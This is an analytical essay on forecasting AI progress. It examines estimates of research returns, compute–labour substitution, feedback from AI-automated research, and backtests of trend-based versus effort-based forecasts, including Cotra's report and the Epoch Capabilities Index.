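The numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over several decades, while available computing power has doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, explain the difference with a standard formula for combining capital and labour:

$$Y = c\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}$$

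*Y* is research output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people and *c* is a constant. Douglas and Verstyuk base the exponents on the American industry that sells research and development services, not on data from AI. Pay makes up about 80% of the value that companies in that industry add, so they give people an exponent of 0.8 and computing power 0.2. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by half a doubling per year. Multiplying by 0.2 gives a tenth of a doubling per year, so growth in computing power alone doubles output every ten years.

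That arithmetic works only if the number of people stays constant. According to Forethought, American programming jobs grew 12-fold between 1970 and 2014. If the relevant workforce grew at that rate, the formula predicts a doubling about every six years. Douglas and Verstyuk include employment when they compare the formula with the full record. Papers and patents mostly exceed the prediction in the early decades and fall short of it in the last decade, as one would expect if the prediction grows too fast.

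The formula has the opposite problem when applied to the performance of AI systems. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. The index rises when someone beats a record or introduces a new benchmark, and it has doubled every two and a half to three years.

They suggest that AI has been taking a growing share of the world's computing, citing the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, which rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. But with a weight of only 0.2, a sixfold rise over 12 years adds just 3% a year to output, and the index grew by more than 25% a year. The formula does much better if *K* grows as fast as the compute used to train milestone models, which doubled about every six months. It then predicts that output doubles every two and a half years. However, those compute figures are for individual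 training runs, and nobody knows whether the compute available for research grew as fast.

The weights may be wrong for today's AI companies, where pay seems to be closer to a third of costs than to 80%. The formula also doesn't account for falling returns, since it assumes the same people and machines produce the same number of papers every year. So it can help a forecaster decide how to combine people and computing power, but it doesn't estimate *r*, the returns to research.

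### How far estimates of *r* can move

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought started from the estimates of *r* that Erdil and colleagues made for computer vision and other software, and added a rough one for algorithms in general. They divided the 28% median yearly improvement that Sherry and Thompson found on very large problems by the 7% growth in computing jobs and degrees, which gives an *r* of about 4. Using Sherry and Thompson's medians for smaller problems would lower *r* to about 2 for problems of size one million and about 0.9 for size one thousand.

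Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is an *r* of 1 to 4. This is higher than most of the figures they started from, because measures of training efficiency leave out two kinds of progress. The first is better post-training and faster ways of running models, which add to the gains from training. The second is new capabilities, which can make a system more useful without making it cheaper. They think each kind could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. They acknowledge that these adjustments are judgements, and together the adjustments could change the estimate more than any of the underlying data.

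Cunningham and colleagues take a simpler approach, assuming that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so *r*, the ratio of their growth rates, is 1. However, the efficiency estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while the staff figures start in 2022 or 2023. If the workforce grew more slowly in the 2010s, *r* was above 1 over the period in which efficiency was measured.

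The table shows *r* recalculated using two measures of effort and two rates of progress. The threefold rate is the standard estimate from the 2024 study, and the tenfold rate is Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training.

| Measure of effort | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff, doubling each year | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| AI chips, growing 3.3-fold each year | 0.9 | 1.9 |

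All four figures are defensible, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. As with narrow and broad counts of researchers, the choice between counting staff and counting chips matters most if the two diverge. If companies stopped hiring but kept buying chips, a forecaster who had counted staff would predict that progress will gradually stop, while one who had counted chips would predict no change.

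Ho argues in his article for Epoch AI that published estimates of *r* probably contain two errors with opposite effects. They use the threefold rate of progress, which he considers outdated and which makes *r* too low. (Replacing it with his tenfold rate doubles *r* in the table, while he expects a several-fold increase.) They also count gains from training larger models as returns to research, which makes *r* too high. If scaling up old ideas produced half of the measured gain, on a log scale, the returns to research alone would be half as large. He isn't sure which correction is bigger.

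### Can researchers make up for a lack of computing power?

A single measure of effort hides the question of whether one input can replace another. A researcher with no chips can't test anything, but a clever researcher may need fewer tests. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage rise in the ratio of compute to labour when labour gets 1% more expensive relative to compute. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. In the usual formula, research effort is

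$$I = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *γ* is the weight on experiment compute. Suppose the weights are equal and experiment compute stays fixed while the number of researchers grows. Research effort then rises by these factors:

| Number of researchers | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
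| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

With complements, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra researchers from adding anything. With substitutes, it only makes them less useful.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate is 2.58, which would mean that companies use about six times as much compute per researcher when wages double relative to the price of compute.

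Companies may instead have bought more chips per researcher just to keep running the same number of useful tests, because realistic experiments needed more compute as the leading models got larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second model, in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages. The estimate of *σ* falls to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring researchers without also running more large experiments produces no extra progress.

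So the data support either conclusion, depending on how one defines an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the model of large experiments, this assumption makes the number of experiments a company could run the same for every company in every year, so a regression can't show much about how companies adjust it. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate from this model could be badly wrong.

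Even with better data, it would be hard to tell how much of AI companies' chip buying was due to falling prices. They bought chips partly because larger models performed better, and they would probably have bought many of them even if prices had not fallen.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect that abundant researchers could make progress with limited compute. They could catch bugs before starting a run, stop failing runs early, and study each result more closely. They could also work on prompting or on the software around a model, which needs fewer large experiments. Small experiments can also be informative. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

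More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't let a company run more experiments at the frontier, because the same improvement also makes the frontier model bigger. The reduction helps only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that don't grow along with the largest models.

On the other side, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that the reverse can happen, since training a model to reason might have looked like a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also quotes Epoch AI arguing from the rest of the economy, where complementary inputs are common, while conceding that nobody has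 a good estimate for AI research.

But a very low *σ* would also limit the gains from extra compute, because the formula treats the two inputs alike. With *σ* at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited compute could at most double the output of a fixed staff, yet the AI researchers of 2012 would surely have got more than twice as much done with today's chips. Perhaps *σ* is low for small changes and higher once people have had time to reorganise their work, in which case no single value will be right for both a hiring freeze and a thousandfold increase in researchers.

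Companies could learn more about how staff and compute affect progress by giving research teams random amounts of each. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### When AI systems do part of the research

Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI systems contributed nothing to research before 2025, though they considered 2024 a borderline case. Researchers can't make that assumption about the present. With the help of AI, a company might do much more research with the same number of staff, so counting people would understate the growth in effort.

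Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from using AI in 2026, according to the documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues, who report this figure, think it is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold. People may be poor judges of their own speed, and an earlier study that measured experienced open-source developers found that the AI tools of early 2025 made them less productive.

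Anthropic also found that the amount of code its engineers merged per person per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This is a count rather than an impression, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Some of the extra code may be padding, and researchers also spend time choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes only that part eight times as fast, the researcher gets through about 1.5 times as much work in total.

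AI systems have also begun to help with some of those tasks. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. It measures an input to research, and the company did not do 100 times as much research as before. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their estimate of *r* because they don't know what fraction of research spending it represents.

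Even a small share of research spending on AI labour could change the estimate of *r*. If running AI researchers took an average of 5% of research spending over those six months, and staff and experiment compute kept tripling every year, total effort under the weighting formula would have risen about 2.1-fold in six months instead of 1.7-fold. If algorithms had improved no faster than before, a forecaster who included AI labour would then estimate an *r* of about 0.7, compared with 1 for one who left it out.

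AI systems contribute more to research as they improve, so research effort is no longer independent of progress. A forecaster who assumes that AI will double research effort next year has already assumed something about how good next year's AI will be. Forecasters therefore have to estimate effort and progress together.

### When research speeds itself up

The extreme case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort *I* is proportional to efficiency *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

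$$\text{growth rate of } A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if *r*, the ratio of lambda to beta, is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. This is why people argue about whether *r* is 0.9 or 1.6, even if they have no interest in ordinary forecasting.

Forethought calculates how different values of *r* would affect the pace of progress, assuming that AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work and that the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Even this "fizzle" would bring a roughly 30-fold improvement within a year, so a value below 1 doesn't rule out a period of very fast progress.

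The estimates of *r* don't quite fit this calculation because most of them measure the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use a model. These two compute requirements may fall at similar rates, but not necessarily.

Past researchers also had more chips every year, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. The value of *r* needed for progress to speed up also depends on *σ*. If *σ* equals 1, *r* multiplied by the weight on labour must be above 1. With the weight of 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk use, *r* has to exceed 1.25. With a weight of a third, which is closer to the share of spending that AI companies seem to devote to staff, it has to exceed 3. If *σ* is below 1, acceleration can't last unless improvements get easier to find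 as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think that exception is fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate without limit even with a fixed number of human researchers.

Research today is only partly automated, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

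Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by about 9% with each point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to pass the threshold, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could pass it soon.

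That conclusion depends on *r* as much as on the productivity figures. The required gain is inversely proportional to *r*. If *r* is 1.9, the value in the earlier table for chips and tenfold progress, the required gain falls to about 8%, and the 9% estimate just exceeds it. If productivity actually only doubled, the estimate falls to about 4% a point, and *r* would have to be around 3.5 for that to be enough.

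Another calculation in the same paper makes the threshold look further away. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the model. The effect on total research is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15% a point, that share would have to be between half and all of the budget, and they think the share is still low.

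A feedback loop could also stall after early gains, because AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two steps in training each use half of the compute, and AI systems cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency doubles and then stops improving until someone makes progress on the other step. Scale-dependent innovations could have a similar effect if they help only in training runs larger than anyone can afford. Cunningham and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that researchers have concentrated on such innovations because they expected more chips, and would look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

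All these calculations treat many copies of a weak AI system as a replacement for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is a mistake, since no number of first-year computer science students would match an exceptional researcher. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency). If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output to only about six times what human researchers could produce alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. If capability improves but efficiency does not, a fixed number of chips is spread over more tasks and does less work on each.

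Progress therefore speeds itself up only if the returns on both capability and efficiency are above 1. Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, based partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For efficiency, which is closer to the *r* in this section, he estimates 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random. That share may be too high, because the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

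The rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, but in none of the fifth with the slowest.

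## Do forecasts based on effort beat extending the trend?

A forecaster needs only the past rate of progress to extend a trend. A forecast based on research effort also needs a measure of effort, an estimate of *r* and a guess at how fast effort will grow, and any of these can be wrong. The extra work is worthwhile only if it makes forecasts more accurate, and there is little direct evidence that it does so for machine learning.

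### What a fair test needs

A fair test would backtest an effort model against two simpler forecasts from the same starting date, one that assumes no further progress and one that assumes progress continues at its past rate. Beating the no-progress forecast shows only that the technology improved, so the effort model also has to beat the constant-growth forecast. It should do so from many starting dates, because a single success could be luck.

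The forecaster also has to choose effort figures for the years after the starting date. Using the actual figures, as Lafond and colleagues did in their backtests of Wright's law, tests whether progress follows effort. But nobody in 2022 knew how many chips AI companies would buy in 2025, so a model that needs those figures could not have helped anyone at the time. A test of usefulness would use effort figures that people could have predicted then, for example from companies' spending plans. If a model did well with actual figures and badly with predicted ones, the error would come from the effort predictions, not the equation.

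Choosing the measures of effort and progress in advance matters too, since someone who tries ten measures will probably find one that beats the trend by chance.

We learn little from even a careful test if effort grows steadily throughout, because the two models then make the same forecast. If effort growth changes, their forecasts diverge slowly. In the earlier example, growth in effort dropped from 25% to 10% a year while efficiency was rising by 50% a year. With a lambda of 1, the effort model's forecast is 2% below the trend after one year, 8% below after two and 34% below after five. Estimates of algorithmic progress in machine learning differ by far more than 8%, so a forecaster would have to wait several years to tell which model forecasts better.

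Nobody seems to have published a test like this for machine learning. The Stockfish comparison was a similar test for a chess engine, but its baseline was the same equation with lambda set to zero, not a simple trend line.

### Forecasting records without counting effort

In the closest work on machine learning, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) forecast how much each new record will improve on the last. They developed their method on speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They had 1,731 speedrunning world records in 25 categories, whereas few machine-learning benchmarks have more than a dozen records.

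In their model, the improvement from one record to the next shrinks as a power of the number of records so far:

$$\log\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}} = e^{\alpha}\, t^{\beta}\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $R_t$ is the time of record number *t*, *β* is negative, and *ε* is luck. (This *β* is not the beta in Jones's equation.) Each category has its own *α* and *β*, but the model assumes these vary around a common average, so data from all the categories help estimate them when one category has few records.

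Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category, then forecast the size of the next 1,481 improvements.

| Forecast | Average error | Error giving more weight to large misses |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.768% | 3.332% |
| Moving average of recent improvements | 0.678% | 3.319% |
| Power-law model | 0.591% | 3.203% |

The model beat the no-improvement forecast on the measure in the last column (*p* < 0.00001), but its lead over the moving average was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). The moving average is the closest thing in this test to extending a trend. It benefited from settings that Erdil and Sevilla chose with hindsight, and from using every record before the one being forecast. The model's advantage was largest when it had only a few records per category to learn from, and had mostly disappeared by 30 records.

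They also forecast what each record would be eight weeks later, which required predicting both when new records would come and how big they would be. The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change.

Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, from results published up to November 2021. For each of the 254 benchmarks with enough data, they left out the latest improvement, fitted the model to the others and forecast the missing one. The model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement, and this difference is again very unlikely to be due to chance.

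A forecast of no improvement is easy to beat, though, because every forecast was for a record that somebody did set. The series were too short for a good moving average, and without one the test can't show that the model beats a trend. Erdil and Sevilla also held back results by order rather than date, so a forecast for a benchmark that people stopped using in 2017 could draw on 2021 results from other benchmarks.

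The fitted *β* for machine learning was about −0.57, so doubling the number of records cuts the typical improvement by a third. In speedrunning it was −0.93, so doubling cuts the improvement by nearly half. Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign that the machine-learning benchmarks were near their limits, even though gains were shrinking. They couldn't tell whether the gains shrank as a power law or exponentially, because both versions forecast about equally well.

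The model also predicts that roughly one improvement in 50 should be ten times as large as recent ones. This fits its actual errors, about 2% of which were off by a factor of more than seven. But if recent improvements have been tiny, one ten times as large may still be small, so these surprises are not the same kind of jump that AI Impacts looked for.

None of this uses data on research effort, so ten records on a benchmark lead to the same forecast whether 20 people worked on it or 20,000. But the timing of records does give some evidence about effort. If people made random draws from a fixed pool at a constant rate, the wait for each record would be about 2.7 times as long as the wait for the previous one. In both speedrunning and machine learning, the waits stayed about constant or grew slowly. Either effort was growing exponentially or the pool was growing, as in Jones's cookbook, and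 nobody can tell which without effort data. Erdil and Sevilla also fitted Jones's effort equation to the speedrunning records, with poor results.

### Scoring the forecast from 2020

Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress is old enough to check against later data. Her report assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the comparison with biology, or fall by about 30% a year overall. The table compares this with two simpler forecasts and with the later figure from Epoch AI.

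| Assumption | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | None |
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| The trend in her main source | 1.7-fold | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 3-fold | 243-fold |

Extending the trend would have been more accurate than Cotra's adjusted version, but still too low by a factor of 18. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was already easy, and measured progress is much slower on easy tasks than on hard ones.

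An effort model would probably have made the same mistake. With *r* estimated from the measured 1.7-fold rate, it would have predicted 1.7-fold again unless effort growth changed. It would have predicted threefold only if the log of effort had grown about twice as fast as before, for long enough for progress to reach its new long-run rate.

Much of Cotra's error may have come from a poor measurement of past progress. The threefold figure is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, and most of that period was over when she wrote. The size of the error also depends on what counts as algorithmic progress. Under Steven Byrnes's narrow definition, which excludes data and the move to transformers, 30% a year is close to his own estimate.

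The error still had large consequences for her forecast. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of her model predicted human-level AI in 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Alexander finds this encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a good forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees and argues that the method is at fault. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. The product of five such guesses is typically off by less than a factor of five. But a mistake in a growth rate, like Cotra's, compounds every year.

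Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges that could change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. An effort model with one fixed value of *r* would have the same weakness.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else. Alexander replied that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed then, so she had little choice about the rate. The reader pointed out that Cotra's later update changed about five other things to reach an earlier date. It is hard to know what she would have done, but the worry is stronger for effort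 models because they give a forecaster more numbers to adjust.

In 2019, the website Metaculus opened a discussion of how to forecast algorithmic progress and posed three short-term questions. The first was whether conceptual insights in AI would keep growing linearly that year. The other two were how little experience a system would need to match OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, by mid-2020, and how little one would need to match an early Atari-playing program by 2020. The discussion page gives no outcomes, so we can't tell from it how accurate the forecasts were. Outcomes alone would not help much in comparing forecasts based on effort with those based on trends, because the two differ little over a year. The game questions also concern experience, which can fall at a different rate from training compute.

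### The capabilities index as a live test

A more recent comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Research inputs roughly tripled each year over the same period.

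Extending the old trend from April 2024 would have badly underestimated progress. GPT-4 Turbo scored 128 that month, and at eight points a year the best score would have reached 145 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, which is 17 points higher, or more than a year of progress at the new pace.

An effort model might not have done better. Suppose algorithms supplied half of the original eight points and growing compute the other half. If compute's contribution stayed the same, algorithms then had to supply 11 points a year instead of four. Effort would have had to jump to nearly three times its previous level with a lambda of 1, or nearly eight times with a lambda of 0.5. To sustain the new pace, effort would then have had to keep growing faster than before, because the benefit of a one-off jump fades as gains get harder.

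No general count of staff or chips is known to have jumped like that in 2024, but effort on one kind of research may have. The speedup roughly coincided with reasoning models and more work on reinforcement learning, which companies had done little of before. A count of that work alone might have shown a huge rise, but a forecaster would have needed to know beforehand to count it. Reasoning also looks like the refills that Evenson and Kislev found in plant breeding.

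The scores don't fit that story perfectly. Epoch AI found that models that don't reason improved by only six points a year, which suggests that the older approach carried on as before. But most of their gains also came after April 2024. Their scores rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. The size of the speedup is uncertain, because the margins of error are several points wide and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain. Growth in the task lengths METR measures sped up by about 40% in October 2024, which supports the idea that something changed.

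Erdil and Sevilla saw similar breaks in a few speedruns, where slow progress suddenly became fast. They had too few examples to model them.

After the break, extending the trend worked very well. The table shows the forecasts that different methods would have given in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, for the best score in June 2026. Both effort forecasts assume that *r* is 1 and that research effort triples each year, which gives threefold annual algorithmic progress. They also use Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that doubling effective compute through better algorithms adds 4.5 points, and assume that doubling training compute adds the same amount.

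| Forecast from August 2025 | Predicted best score, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 150 |
| Average pace since GPT-4 in March 2023 | 158 |
| Straight line through record scores since September 2024 | 162 |
| Effort model, if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 163 |
| Effort model, if training compute stays the same | 156 |
| **Actual score** | **162** (90% interval 159–166) |

The same straight line gives 165 for September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, that month's new leader.

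This backtest is not quite fair. The better of the two trend lines starts in September 2024, and a forecaster with only a year of data might not have trusted the new pace. The test also uses today's scores rather than those available in August 2025. Epoch AI refits the index whenever new models and benchmarks come in, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, according to Globaia, an organisation that charts the index. And the effort forecasts use estimates from after August 2025.

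Even so, the table shows why we can't use this period to test which approach forecasts better. Once efficiency has settled into its long-run growth, it follows a straight line on the index as long as effort grows at a steady rate, however fast. The line would bend only if the growth rate of effort changed.

The steady pace counts against effort models in which gains never get harder and the pace is proportional to effort. If effort tripled every year, the yearly contribution from algorithms would too. Starting from seven points a year in September 2024, algorithms alone would have added about 52 points in two years, while the whole index rose by only 29. But with a lambda of 0.5, algorithms would have added 26 points, which is possible if larger training runs added almost nothing.

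The main uncertainty is how much algorithms and data added. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year on their scale, and they estimate that algorithms and data account for about half of that. The other half, left for compute, is an average over years when training runs grew quickly, but the largest runs may not have grown much recently. A newsletter in Epoch AI's collection reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

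If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would supply about eight of the 14 points, and algorithms would need to improve only 2.4-fold a year to supply the rest. If training compute did not grow at all, algorithms would have to improve 8.6-fold a year. With effort tripling each year, the same straight line is therefore consistent with an *r* of 0.8 in the first case and 2 in the second. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which may account for some of the gain.

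AI tools may have raised research effort above its trend in 2026, but the index is too imprecise to show this yet. Assuming a lambda of 1 and that algorithms contribute seven points a year, doubling effort at the start of the year would have added at most about five extra points to the index by September. The margin of error for a leading model is about three points either way, so a smaller increase in effort would be easy to miss.

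### A forecast that uses both

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines a trend with research effort to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model uses METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need. The growth of computing power and research labour then affects how soon companies reach that amount.

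Modelling effort matters most when forecasting later dates. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project notes that growth in compute and human labour slows later in the model's forecast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes three years. If growth has slowed to threefold a year, the same increase takes more than six. A small rise in the effective compute required can therefore delay the forecast date by years if it pushes that date into the period of slower growth. Extending a trend over time would not account for this unless the forecaster adjusted the trend by hand.

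The main criticism in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is that the model depends too much on the trend in task length. One parameter sets whether each doubling of task length is easier or harder than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Suppose task length has to double ten more times, and the first doubling takes one unit of progress. If every doubling takes the same amount, the total is ten units. If each takes 10% less than the one before, the total is 6.5 units, and if each takes 10% more, it is 16. It is hard to distinguish these cases with a few years of data on task length, and better data on research effort wouldn't help.

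METR also objects to the model's complexity. It has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight. A detailed model can represent more of what drives progress, but it is harder to understand and can fit past data too closely. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, thinks models of automated research still omit how well anyone could divide work among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results. Adding that would mean yet another parameter with very little data behind it.

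The model's forecasts are too recent to score, and they have changed quickly. Three months after AI Futures Project published the model, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Regular updates like these could eventually provide the backtest that machine learning lacks, if each one also included the group's expected growth in research effort and a plain trend forecast.
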